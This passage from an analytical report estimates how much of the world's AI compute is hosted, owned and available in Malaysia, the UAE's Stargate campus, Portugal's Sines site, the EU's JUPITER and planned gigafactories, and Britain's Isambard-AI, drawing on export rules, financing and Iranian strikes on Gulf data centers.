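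If Chinese tenants left, Malaysia's hosted compute would stay the same until the owners moved the chips. The compute available to Malaysians might even grow, because the owners would need new customers and might lower their prices. DayOne and its lenders could lose more. A group of seven banks recently lent DayOne another RM15 billion for Johor, according to Baxtel.

Hosting so much compute gives Malaysia some bargaining power. DealStreetAsia's *Malaysia reins in data centre growth, complicating China's AI chip access* cites the consultancy DC Byte's estimate that Malaysia had more than two-thirds of the data center capacity under construction in Southeast Asia's five main growth markets. Developers can't easily move a half-finished campus, and the United States needs Malaysia's cooperation to find out where chips go. Malaysia has less bargaining power over new sites, because ByteDance has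 already booked capacity in Thailand and Finland, and Batam is close to Johor.

### Malaysia's rules for chips and data centers

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits for exporting US-made high-performance AI chips or moving them through the country. It introduced the rule under US pressure to stop Chinese companies from using the region to get around export controls. The rule doesn't affect the rental business, because the rented chips stay in Johor and Chinese companies use them over the internet.

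Malaysia's limits on data centers have more to do with resources. DealStreetAsia reported that shortages of grid capacity and water had begun to slow the boom. Baxtel reports that in October 2026, Deputy Prime Minister Fadillah Yusof told parliament the government had approved a rule requiring data centers to get at least 30% of their power from renewable sources. For a site like Nusajaya, 30% of the IT power alone is about 140 megawatts. DayOne already buys some renewable electricity under long-term contracts, so the rule may raise its costs without preventing it from expanding.

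## United Arab Emirates: the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi

Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi, had no confirmed AI compute in early December 2026, whereas the far less famous large sites in Johor are running and have tenants. Its first two buildings should more than triple the AI compute hosted in the United Arab Emirates, to about 0.9% of the world total, but the likely user is the US company OpenAI. The site is also close to an air base that Iran has targeted this year.

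### Five gigawatts, one gigawatt and 200 megawatts

News reports often treat three projects of very different sizes as one. The largest is the UAE–US AI Campus, which the two countries' presidents unveiled in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes 5 gigawatts of data centers on 10 square miles. Stargate UAE, the first cluster on that campus, has a planned capacity of 1 gigawatt. The smallest project is Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts, which consist of two buildings.

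Sources also use "first phase" to mean different things. The Commerce Department uses it for the 1-gigawatt cluster, while El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* uses it for the 200 megawatts.

| Project (each includes the one above) | Power | Compute | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two buildings | 200 MW | 253,000 H100e | finished or nearly finished, not confirmed as running |
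| Stargate UAE | 1,000 MW | 2,021,000 H100e | projected for January 2028 |
| UAE–US AI Campus | 5,000 MW | no firm estimate | officials are redesigning most of it |

The compute figures come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, whose November 18 update still listed the site as under construction, with 0 megawatts and 0 H100e. Its December 1 entry, which shows two buildings running, is a projection. The latest satellite image, from November 2025, is more than a year old and shows two partly built buildings and no clear sign of others. Epoch AI estimated the opening date by comparing them with a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate. That data center is more than a year behind schedule and is now due in December 2026. The Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months less advanced than the one in Ajman but were going up faster.

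More recent evidence suggests the projection is roughly right. In October, El Colombiano reported that the 200 megawatts were almost finished, and an executive at a state-owned AI company said work had never stopped during the war. According to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026), the UAE's ambassador in Washington announced the first delivery on May 8, without saying how many chips had arrived or where they would go. The buildings may well open within weeks, but it would be premature to count them as operating compute in early December.

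### The UAE's share before and after

Excluding the large planned sites, Epoch AI's list of clusters gives the UAE at most about 100,000 H100e. The true figure could be lower, because the list gave planned opening dates, or higher, because the list is incomplete. With 100,000 as the starting point and a world total of 38 million H100e, the UAE hosts about 0.26% of the world's AI compute.

The 1-gigawatt cluster needs a later world total. January 2028 is about 13 months away, so at the 2.6-fold annual growth that Epoch AI found, the total would be

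38 million × 2.6^(13/12) ≈ 107 million H100e

| Date and stage | UAE hosted compute | World | UAE share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026, before Stargate UAE | 100,000 H100e | 38.0 million | 0.26% |
| Late 2026, with 200 MW | 353,000 H100e | 38.3 million | 0.92% |
| Early 2028, still with 200 MW | 353,000 H100e | 107 million | 0.33% |
| Early 2028, with 1 GW | 2,121,000 H100e | 107 million | 2.0% |

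The first two buildings would multiply the UAE's hosted compute by 3.5 and then make up 72% of it. This multiple depends on how much compute the country already has, which is uncertain. If it already had 300,000 H100e, the buildings would multiply its compute by only 1.8, and its share would rise from 0.8% to 1.4%. In both cases, the share would rise by about 0.66 percentage points.

The UAE's likely share of world AI compute in 2028 is 2.0%, assuming that construction goes smoothly. Dividing the finished cluster's compute by today's world total would give 5.3%, which is well over twice as high. Epoch AI's projection for January 2028 has construction of eight more buildings starting at various times from about December 2025, but the satellite images are too old to show whether any of them were started. The war with Iran began two months after the first planned start. If the full gigawatt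 arrived a year late with the same chips, the UAE's share would be about 0.8%, though a later cluster would probably get faster chips.

Most of the campus's planned compute is in the part that has not been built. The last 800 megawatts would add 1.77 million H100e. That is about 2,200 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 1,300 in the first two buildings, because Epoch AI assumes the later capacity will use newer chips.

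Stargate UAE is due to have 1 gigawatt of capacity for AI, about as much as the whole Middle East and North Africa had for every kind of data center in the first quarter of 2026. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia’s AI race puts power infrastructure to the test* reports that Saudi Arabia had 467 megawatts of data center capacity that quarter, or 47% of the regional total, which puts that total at about 1 gigawatt.

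### Who builds, owns and uses it

G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, is building the campus. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. Several US companies are to help operate the data centers. G42's partners for Stargate UAE are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the user of the chips and thinks G42 probably owns them.

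If that is right, Stargate UAE will count as both hosted and owned compute for the UAE but mostly as available compute for an American developer. Malaysia's position is weaker, since foreign companies own most of the compute it hosts. But the UAE's rights as an owner are limited. The Commerce Department's 2025 announcement reserves the campus's compute for US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, and the two governments are to tighten checks on who those companies' customers are.

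The US approved the chips in stages. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026). At 2.5 H100e each, they would provide about 88,000 H100e, a third of what the first two buildings need.

In July 2026 the department went much further. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists the organisations that can now receive AI chips in the UAE without an export license:

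- UAE government agencies
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until April 6, 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

No other Middle Eastern country had this status when the rule came out, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a broader US rule of November 2026 kept the exemption for preapproved organisations.

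The exemption doesn't cover Emirati state-owned corporations, government contractors or grant recipients. A local start-up that wants its own advanced chips must get a license or apply to join the list. Every end user of an exempt shipment must be on the list, although Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* notes that intermediaries need not be.

### What the UAE gave in return

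The UAE agreed to invest in American data centers and to cut its AI ties with China, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) states that the UAE reaffirmed in July a promise of "matching investments" in US AI infrastructure. If "matching" means an equal sum, Emirati investors would have to put about $37.9 billion, the estimated cost of Stargate UAE, into US sites.

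Some of the money also buys compute that Emirati companies can use. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) reports that Core42 is expanding at the Lake Mariner site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis. Both sites are out of range of Iranian missiles. At the 1,100 H100e per megawatt typical of the largest US sites, those 80 megawatts would hold about 88,000 H100e, almost as much as the UAE's starting point at home.

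The security conditions are meant to stop Chinese companies from getting the chips or using them remotely. A US official told Congress in February that G42 had agreed to build a system that would let American policymakers check who was using its clusters. Public descriptions of the system don't cover what it would record or how quickly US officials could act on that information. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative US think tank, argues that being a good military partner doesn't prove that the UAE can keep a data center secure.

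Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports that Emirati officials have described a plan to make G42 a US company with mostly American investors. The July rule requires G42 and Core42 to become US companies by April 6 or apply for renewed approval, but it doesn't define a US company. June Park, a political economist quoted by EnterpriseAM, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the present status without restructuring. If G42 did become American, any chips it owned would count as US-owned compute instead of UAE-owned, even though they stayed in Abu Dhabi.

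The arrangement could also change with American politics. Shortly before Donald Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Democrats in Congress call this a conflict of interest, which the White House denies. The official in charge of export controls testified that he had not discussed the UAE's chips with the Trump family.

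### How much Emirati users could get

Epoch AI cites reported export agreements that would let G42, Oracle or both buy 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. If those were GB300s, they would provide 250,000 H100e a year, almost exactly enough for the first two buildings. Two years of purchases would provide 500,000 H100e by January 2028, about a quarter of the finished cluster, and US companies would have to supply the rest. The July rule lifted such limits, at least until April, so these estimates fit the original agreements better than current law.

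For comparison, the United States approved 300,000 chips for Qatar in November 2026, with up to 200,000 for American-owned data centers and the rest for QAI, a Qatari state-owned company, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). QAI's share is therefore at least a third.

| Assumption | Available to Emirati users with 200 MW | With 1 GW |
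|---|---|---|
| OpenAI rents everything | none | none |
| Emirati users get a third, as in Qatar's deal | 84,000 H100e | 674,000 H100e |
| Emirati users get 100,000 chips a year | 250,000 H100e | 500,000 H100e |

The finished cluster would therefore raise the share of the world's compute hosted in the country by 1.9 percentage points, but the share that Emirati users can run themselves would rise by only between zero and about 0.6 points. The 100,000-chip row is also a high estimate, because Oracle might take part of the quota and G42 can rent its own chips to OpenAI.

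Emiratis can still buy access to finished models while OpenAI rents the chips. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, says the completed cluster could connect every UAE government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. They would be customers of a service, and OpenAI would decide which models to offer and what research to use the chips for.

The chips' location matters to some of these customers. Core42 already runs a cloud service on Microsoft's Azure platform for more than 47 Abu Dhabi government bodies, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE pushes sovereign AI as regulated sectors accelerate adoption* (2026). A Core42 executive says that agencies and banks often find a suitable product but can't use it until they can show where their data will be stored. Even American-operated chips in Abu Dhabi can help solve that problem, but they wouldn't give an Emirati laboratory the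 weeks of uninterrupted time on thousands of chips that it would need to train a large model.

### Electricity

The UAE used 173 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, about 3 TWh of it in data centers, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. If the whole campus drew 5 gigawatts all year, it would use

5 GW × 8,760 hours = 43.8 TWh

or a quarter of current national demand. By the same calculation, Stargate UAE would use 8.8 TWh, about 5% of demand and nearly three times as much as all the country's data centers use now. The first 200 megawatts would use 1.8 TWh, or 1%.

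Cooling adds to actual electricity consumption, while idle time reduces it. If cooling and other overhead add 30% to the computers' power use and the average load is 70%, a gigawatt of computers would use 8.0 TWh a year.

The electricity costs little compared with the chips. Khaleej Times' *Taweelah C* (2026) describes a new 2.6-gigawatt gas plant in Abu Dhabi that will cost 7.76 billion dirhams (about $2.1 billion). The plant could power Stargate UAE twice over, and its cost is about 6% of the cluster's price. But it isn't due to start until 2029, a year after the campus is projected to reach its full gigawatt. It also has to meet growing demand from homes and other businesses, and back up solar plants when their output falls.

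### The strikes of March 2026

The war began in February 2026 with US and Israeli air strikes on Iran, which retaliated against Gulf countries that host American forces. In March, Iranian strikes damaged two of Amazon's data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, when the company said it couldn't restore data that customers had kept only in one of its UAE zones. A zone is a group of data centers meant to fail independently of other zones.

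In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target in a video that included a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project told Reuters that the map was accurate. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where US troops are stationed.

Amazon's customers could have protected their files cheaply by keeping a copy in another country, but an AI cluster has no comparable backup. A spare for Stargate UAE would need another 2 million H100e, costing roughly $38 billion, and its owner would be unlikely to leave such useful hardware idle.

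In early 2028 the Abu Dhabi campus would have about 95% of the UAE's hosted compute, so losing it would reduce the country's share from 2.0% to 0.1%. Losing Colossus 2 would lower the US share by only about one percentage point. OpenAI could absorb the loss of the Abu Dhabi campus more easily than the UAE could, because its planned American Stargate sites should together have about ten times as much compute.

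### The redesign

Six unnamed people told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising its plans for the campus because of the attacks. Four of them said it would probably become a network of sites around the country. Officials were considering underground buildings, and two people said data centers for the most sensitive data, such as the military's, might go inside mountains in the north and northeast. The plans also include drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment and blast-resistant concrete.

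The redesign mainly affects the other 4 gigawatts. Reuters' sources expected the first phase to go ahead at the original site, with some extra protection. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) gives a different impression, but $30 billion is the price Reuters gives for the 1-gigawatt cluster, which is the part expected to stay at the original site. Reuters couldn't establish how close officials were to a final plan or how it would affect costs and dates. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it reviewed the details continuously.

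Another developer, an Emirati company, plans to build a 200-megawatt AI site at Al Ain airport, with underground halls and two independent grid connections, according to Al Bayan's *«سينتكس» تخطط لمجمع ذكاء اصطناعي بسعة 200 ميجاواط في العين*. The company wants to start operating the site in 2028 but hasn't yet signed a binding contract with a customer.

### What dispersal buys and costs

If an enemy has a 10% chance of destroying any given site in a year, keeping all the chips at one site means a 10% chance of losing them all. Dividing the same chips among five sites with independent risks leaves the average loss at 10%, but it cuts the chance of losing everything to 1 in 100,000 and raises the chance of losing at least one site to 41%. Real attacks aren't independent, because an enemy that can hit one site may be able to hit several. Smaller sites might be less tempting targets, but each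 needs its own air defences, and the UAE has a limited number of interceptors to share among them.

Zanon sees drawbacks to dispersal in power connections, cooling and training performance. The first two arise mainly because each site needs its own spare equipment. For example, a 1-gigawatt site might need ten 100-megawatt transformers and one spare, or 11 in total. Five 200-megawatt sites would each need two transformers and a spare, or 15 in total. Dispersed sites would also need more spare pumps and chillers, and an underground hall needs a way to carry its heat to the surface. New grid connections can take longer to build than power plants. In neighboring Saudi Arabia, an investment executive told Arab News that substations and transmission lines, more than generation, would determine which data centers opened on time.

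Splitting the finished cluster among several sites would limit the size of training runs, by an amount that depends on the links between the sites. At one site, its 2.02 million H100e could do about 7×10^27 operations in 100 days, at 40% of peak speed. Split among five unconnected sites, the same chips could do only 1.4×10^27 operations on any one model in that time. Fast fibre could recover much of the difference, and distance would hardly matter in a country only a few hundred kilometres across.

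Linking sites for training also removes some of the protection that dispersal provides. If a run uses all five sites, damage to any one of them interrupts it, and in the example above such damage is four times as likely as damage to a single large site. The developer could restart from the last saved version on the remaining four sites, losing some time and a fifth of its chips.

Inference is much easier than training to spread across sites. Each site can run its own copy of the same model, and if one fails, the others can take over some of its users. The campus's announced purpose was largely inference, since the Commerce Department said it would let US companies serve the nearly half of the world's population living within 2,000 miles. Splitting the campus would reduce performance only slightly for that use, though the loss would be greater if the UAE wants OpenAI or anyone else to train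 the largest models there.

### American influence and American exposure

Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025), in *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, argued that the Gulf deals strengthened US leadership in AI and that the United States could manage the security risks. The UAE's dependence on the United States supports this argument. American companies supply most of its advanced chips and much of the software, and its ambassador says the country is deliberately not diversifying. If Washington stopped new shipments after the first 200 megawatts, the UAE's share of world AI compute would fall from 0.92% to about 0.14% in two years at the current rate of world growth, even if all its installed chips kept running.

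Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute thinks the dependence may lessen, because investing in American AI gives the Gulf more autonomy over time. The UAE also has influence over the United States. The July rule followed Emirati air strikes on Iran and direct lobbying of the White House, and a $38 billion cluster running OpenAI's work would give the United States one more reason to defend Abu Dhabi.

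The case against the project is stronger after the war than it was in 2025. Export controls don't protect against missiles, and Iran has published the location of the part of the campus that is furthest along. Air defences may protect it, and the contractors reportedly kept working through the attacks. Still, the plan would put more compute within Iran's reach than Colossus 2 has now, and Iran has already hit data centers in the UAE.

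How much the United States gives up depends partly on where the chips would have gone otherwise. If all 2.02 million H100e would have gone to American sites, Stargate UAE would lower the US share in early 2028 by about 1.9 percentage points. Matching investments would offset this only if they added chips in the United States beyond those American companies would have bought anyway. While chips are scarce, the Emirati money may mostly change who owns them.

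## Portugal and the European Union: Sines, JUPITER and the planned gigafactories

One building at Sines, on Portugal's Atlantic coast, has more AI compute than JUPITER, Europe's first exascale supercomputer. Microsoft uses the chips at Sines, while researchers and companies across Europe can apply for time on JUPITER, which is in Germany. The European Union also wants up to seven larger sites, called AI gigafactories, but as of early December 2026 it had not chosen anyone to build them.

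### Sines

The developer Start Campus began clearing land at Sines in January 2022 and finished its first building in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Start Campus Sines Data Campus* (2026) finds that the building probably did no AI work until early 2026, when Nscale, a British cloud company, installed 12,600 of Nvidia's GB300 chips there for Microsoft. The chips provide about 32,000 H100e and need 33 megawatts of IT power.

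A second building, of 200 megawatts, should bring the site to 472,000 H100e. Epoch AI projects that it will open at the end of September 2027, but that may be too early. Crews had only begun clearing the land in April 2026, and Nscale (2026) promises Microsoft more than 66,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell, "starting in late 2027".

Nscale's announced investment of €695 million ($812 million) covers the second building and shared infrastructure. Epoch AI expects the expansion to cost about $7.5 billion including hardware, so the announced investment is about a ninth of the total.

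| Date | Sines | World | Sites' share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 32,000 H100e | 20.2 million | 0.16% |
| Late November 2026 | 32,000 H100e | 38 million | 0.08% |
| September 2027, if on time | 472,000 H100e | 84 million | 0.56% |
| March 2028, if six months late | 472,000 H100e | 136 million | 0.35% |

The April world total comes from Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*, and the last two totals assume 2.6-fold annual growth. Sines's share halved in eight months even though it lost no chips, and a six-month delay would reduce its projected 2027 share by more than a third.

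Nobody has published a good estimate of Portugal's other AI compute. If it were 5,000 H100e, a figure chosen only for illustration, the first building would have multiplied the national total by about seven and would now account for 86% of it. The second building would raise the total to 95 times the original 5,000 H100e.

Most of this does little for Portuguese users in particular. Sines counts as hosted compute for Portugal, owned compute for Britain, and available compute for Microsoft and its customers. Nscale says the new chips will serve Microsoft's European customers, so companies in Porto and Rotterdam can both rent them through Microsoft's cloud. The Porto company could still do so if the chips were in Rotterdam.

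Portuguese researchers can also use the EU's public machines. The University of Lisbon planned to use JUPITER to develop open language models that support all European languages, according to ITPro's *Europe's first exascale supercomputer, Jupiter, is now live*. NVIDIA counted 33 teams among the machine's first users. If those teams had divided all of JUPITER equally, each would have had about 730 H100e, or 2% of what Sines has. Each team's actual share is probably lower, since many other projects need time on the machine too.

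Reserving part of Sines for Portuguese users could have given them much more compute. Five percent of the site would be 1,600 H100e today and 23,600 after the expansion, which is almost as much as all of JUPITER.

### JUPITER

JUPITER opened at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. "Exascale" means that it can do about 10^18 operations per second on 64-bit numbers, the precise format that climate models and other simulations need. von St. Vieth (2025), in *JUPITER*, describes about 6,000 nodes, each with four of Nvidia's GH200 chips. A GH200 combines an ordinary processor with one H100 GPU, as heise online's *Jupiter Booster* explains, which makes the conversion easy:

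6,000 × 4 × 1 H100e = 24,000 H100e

That is 0.06% of the world total, and Colossus 2 has about 61 times as much. Jülich projected more than 70 "AI exaflops", or 7×10^19 operations per second. The 24,000 GPUs can do only about 4.7×10^19 on 8-bit numbers without sparsity, so Jülich's figure probably assumes sparsity.

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), the EU body that buys supercomputers together with national governments, paid for half of JUPITER. According to Jülich Supercomputing Centre's *Gauss AI Compute Competition for JUPITER use starts* (2025), Germany's federal research ministry and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia each paid a quarter. If computing time is divided in proportion to funding, European and German bodies each have about 12,000 H100e to allocate.

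Researchers anywhere in Europe can apply for computing time on JUPITER through EuroHPC's calls for projects, as EuroHPC JU's *JUPITER launching Europe's exascale era* (2025) describes. German AI groups can also enter a national competition run by the Gauss Centre for Supercomputing. Start-ups and larger companies can use the JUPITER AI Factory, which offers computing time, training, consulting and help with data. heise online's *JUPITER* reports that the AI Factory will add a separate module, JARVIS, to run trained models.

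Access has been harder in practice. TechCentral.ie's *Jupiter supercomputer* reports that bureaucracy delayed German start-ups, while Tilde, a language technology company, got access by applying through the EU instead. Jülich has also had trouble with cooling, power supply and processor integration, and Germany has too few GPU specialists. Some of these problems are common to any new machine, but an H100e is less useful to a start-up if it has to wait months for it than if it can rent one the same day.

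JUPITER belongs to a network of 19 "AI factories" in 16 countries. These are public supercomputing centers that support AI users. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose* defines them as EuroHPC supercomputers with up to 25,000 H100e added. Even if all 19 reached that size, they would have a total of 475,000 H100e, about what Epoch AI projects for Sines alone.

### What the EU wants to build

The gigafactories are meant to be several times larger than JUPITER and to handle very large models from development to everyday use. The EU divided them into two lots, one for medium sites and one for large sites, with separate bids for each. The figures below come from EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026) and Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*.

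| | Lot 1, medium | Lot 2, large |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | up to 4 | up to 3 |
| Minimum compute, first phase | 25,000 H100e | 40,000 H100e |
| Minimum compute, second phase | 75,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e |
| EU money per project, first phase | up to €100 million | up to €200 million |
| EU money per project, second phase | up to €400 million more | up to €800 million more |
| Possible hosts | Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France, Poland | Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain |

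Seven projects at minimum size would together have 220,000 H100e after the first phase and 600,000 after the second. A gigafactory with 100,000 H100e would need about 45 megawatts, far less than the gigawatt its name might suggest, if its chips were as efficient as those Epoch AI expects in Sines' second building.

Bidders may well propose more than the minimum, because the number of chips counts towards their score. The EU hopes for €30 billion of public and private investment. That would buy about 2 million H100e at about $17,000 each, Epoch AI's implied cost for the Sines expansion, though some of the money will have to pay for other things.

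The EU's full contribution to the planned gigafactories would be €5 billion, matched by national governments, but most of the EU money is not secured. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports a firm EU commitment of around €1 billion, enough for the first phases. The other €4 billion depends on an EU budget that starts in 2028 and that governments have not yet agreed.

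### Who would get time on a gigafactory

Under *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the EU can pay up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment or buy access time of the same value. Host governments must at least match the EU's contribution. The EU and the host governments each get computing time in proportion to what they pay. In the current call, the public bodies buy access time.

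Suppose Portugal hosts a site of 100,000 H100e, and the EU and Portugal each pay 17%. The EU would have 17,000 H100e to allocate across Europe, the Portuguese government would have another 17,000 for users it chose, and the consortium that built the site would sell access to the remaining 66,000. Portugal's 17,000 would be more than half of what Microsoft has at Sines now, and about 23 times the Lisbon team's equal share of JUPITER.

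The EU's share of computing time would be free for public bodies, for small and growing companies' own innovation projects, and for industrial research that certain EU programmes fund or endorse. The EU can also hold competitions that award free computing time for developing open frontier models. Large companies doing ordinary commercial work would have to buy time from the consortium.

Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports complaints that public money covers only the AI chips. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories* gives a broader list that includes storage, networking and software but leaves out the building and general site utilities. The consortium also pays for electricity and staff, so public bodies would cover well under a third of the full cost.

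### Where selection stands

EuroHPC opened the call on July 30, 2026, with a deadline of November 12. In October it moved the deadline to December 3 after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The absence of bids was weak evidence of a lack of interest, since bidders for large contracts often submit at the last moment. An earlier, informal round had drawn 77 proposals.

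EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gives a deadline of February 4, 2027, for Lot 1, which was delayed because governments needed more time to commit their own money. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that bidders for Lot 2, which includes Portugal, now have until December 30.

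The Commission still expects to choose winners in early 2027. EuroHPC's provisional timetable allows seven weeks between the deadline and the ranking, so Lot 1 would be ranked in late March. The winners would then have up to 18 months to open, so the first phases should start running around autumn 2028. Their combined minimum of 220,000 H100e would be less than 0.1% of the world's stock of AI compute if that stock grows 2.6-fold a year until then, or about 0.14% if it doubles each year.

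### Europe's total

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, estimates that Europe now has roughly 5% of the world's AI compute, down from 6 or 7% in early 2025. This figure includes Norway and the United Kingdom, so the EU's own share is lower.

The forecast for Europe, which measures compute by power, is about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and almost 21 in 2031. The world had about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. At the forecast's current growth rate of 2.2-fold a year, the world total would reach 66 gigawatts by the end of the year. Europe's 2 gigawatts would be only 3% of that, so its share may already be well below 5%.

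If Europe has 3 to 5% of the world's AI compute, it would have 1.1 to 1.9 million H100e, about as much as Malaysia hosts. Sines would account for 2 to 3% of the European total and JUPITER for 1 to 2%. The planned gigafactories add nothing to that total yet, but their minimum of 600,000 H100e would equal a third to a half of it.

### Testing the 2031 forecast

Europe 2031's forecast adds up existing and announced data centers and assumes that developers will complete most of the announced ones. The projects below are at very different stages.

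| Stage | Project | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Operating | Sines, first building | 33 MW, 32,000 H100e |
| Operating | JUPITER | 24,000 H100e |
| Financed, with a customer | Sines, second building | 200 MW, 440,000 H100e |
| Partly financed, no builder chosen | Gigafactories, first phase | at least 220,000 H100e |
| Announced | Gigafactories, second phase | at least 380,000 H100e more |
| Announced | Rest of the Sines campus | about 970 MW |
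| Announced | Four large sites in France | 1,850 MW, about 2.4 million H100e |

The French plans come from Epoch AI's list of clusters, and some may have advanced since it recorded them. One is a gigawatt campus for the French AI developer Mistral. The other three belong to Sesterce, a cloud company whose announced power and chip numbers don't match. Epoch AI trusted the power figures and worked out the number of chips from them.

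These are only some of Europe's projects, but they show how much the forecast depends on plans. To reach 21 gigawatts by the end of 2031, Europe would have to add about 3.8 gigawatts a year, equivalent to 19 buildings like the second one at Sines. France is forecast to have 37% of the total, about 7.8 gigawatts, but the four sites in the table would supply less than a quarter of that.

If Europe completes only half of the additional 19 gigawatts, it would have 11.5 gigawatts, or 3.1% of the 370 gigawatts forecast worldwide. If it completes a quarter, it would have 1.8%. The world total would hardly change, because chip production limits it and other countries would take the chips.

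The forecast for 2028, when Europe's share is supposed to peak at 8%, looks harder to meet than the one for 2031. If world capacity grows at a steadily slowing rate and reaches 370 gigawatts in 2031, it would be about 125 gigawatts at the end of 2027, and 8% of that is 10 gigawatts. Europe would need five times its 2026 capacity within one or two years, before most gigafactories could open. By 2031, developers will have had time to build sites they haven't announced yet. The second building at Sines, for example, should take only about 18 months from land clearing to opening, if Epoch AI's date is right.

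### Build large, spread out or rent

Supporters of very large sites want Europe to be able to train its own frontier models. A gigafactory with 100,000 H100e could do about 3.5×10^26 operations in 100 days, by the same calculation as for Colossus 2. All seven minimum-size projects on one site could do 2.1×10^27, less than half of what Colossus 2 could do now. The EU's rules let a consortium link sites in several countries, but don't require the seven winners to work together.

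Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, wants a Europe-wide programme much larger than the present one. In The Next Web's *The EU's €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart*, he calls national planning "completely stupid". The funding rules make such planning hard to avoid because each government pays for a site on its own territory, and a Portuguese minister would struggle to justify spending hundreds of millions of euros on a data center in Finland.

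Others doubt that enough customers want to train large models. Industry experts cited by Fakti.bg say about 70% of current demand is for running models, while the call expects gigafactories to split their capacity equally between training models and running them. Smaller sites in several countries would suit that demand better. Bertelsmann Stiftung recommends that bidders show firm commitments from users and size their sites for Europe's actual AI industry. It also thinks gigafactories need to offer software and expert help to compete with private clouds.

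Renting compute is already normal for many start-ups. Synthesia, which makes AI video software, told S&P Global (2025) that it builds on Amazon's and Google's clouds because moving commercial software onto EU supercomputers is difficult. Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis, quoted by Mobile Europe, suggests that public money might do more if it encouraged Europeans to use AI. By Bologa's figures, AI is central to the business of 13% of companies in Europe, compared with 49% in the United States.

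Cheap rental of compute doesn't resolve concerns about who controls it. Europe 2031 argues that foreign governments will hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's compute. KI Bundesverband (2026), a German association of AI companies, asked EuroHPC to reject any consortium dominated by a non-European hyperscaler. EuroHPC's plans require a European-controlled coordinator but allow foreign hyperscalers to be "anchor customers" that control the capacity they rent.

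Some sites may get built only because of that permission. Deutsche Telekom's chief executive has said the company will take part only if industry and government guarantee demand, and a hyperscaler could guarantee much of it. If one rented the whole commercial part of a gigafactory, two thirds of the site would work much like Sines. European public users would still have the other third, whereas Portugal is not known to have reserved any capacity at Sines.

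Building and renting are also less distinct than the debate suggests, since the EU plans to pay for the gigafactories by renting time in them. Some of the sites may open even if their bids fail. České Radiokomunikace, a Czech bidder, is already building a data center near Prague and will run it regardless, according to e15's *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard*. Public money there would add little to the compute hosted in Europe, but it would change who could use that compute.

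All three approaches depend on American chips for now. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the winners get hardware. EuroHPC's draft contract terms require any gigafactory that uses American chips to comply with US restrictions on their use.

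## Britain and India: public machines and subsidised GPU time

Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, has about a sixth as much AI compute as Microsoft rents at Sines, yet more than 4,000 people used it in its first year. India's government offers researchers and start-ups about eight times as many chips as Isambard-AI has, but most of them are idle. The British government bought its machine and awards time on it, whereas the Indian government pays part of users' bills for chips that private companies buy.

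### Isambard-AI

The full machine opened on July 17, 2025, according to the University of Bristol's *UK’s most powerful supercomputer launches in Bristol* (2025). It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, the same type JUPITER uses, so it provides 5,448 H100e. That is 0.014% of the world total, and Colossus 2 has about 270 times as much.

The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer* gives the machine's speed as over 21 exaflops. Like Jülich's figure for JUPITER, this evidently assumes sparsity, and without it the speed is about half that.

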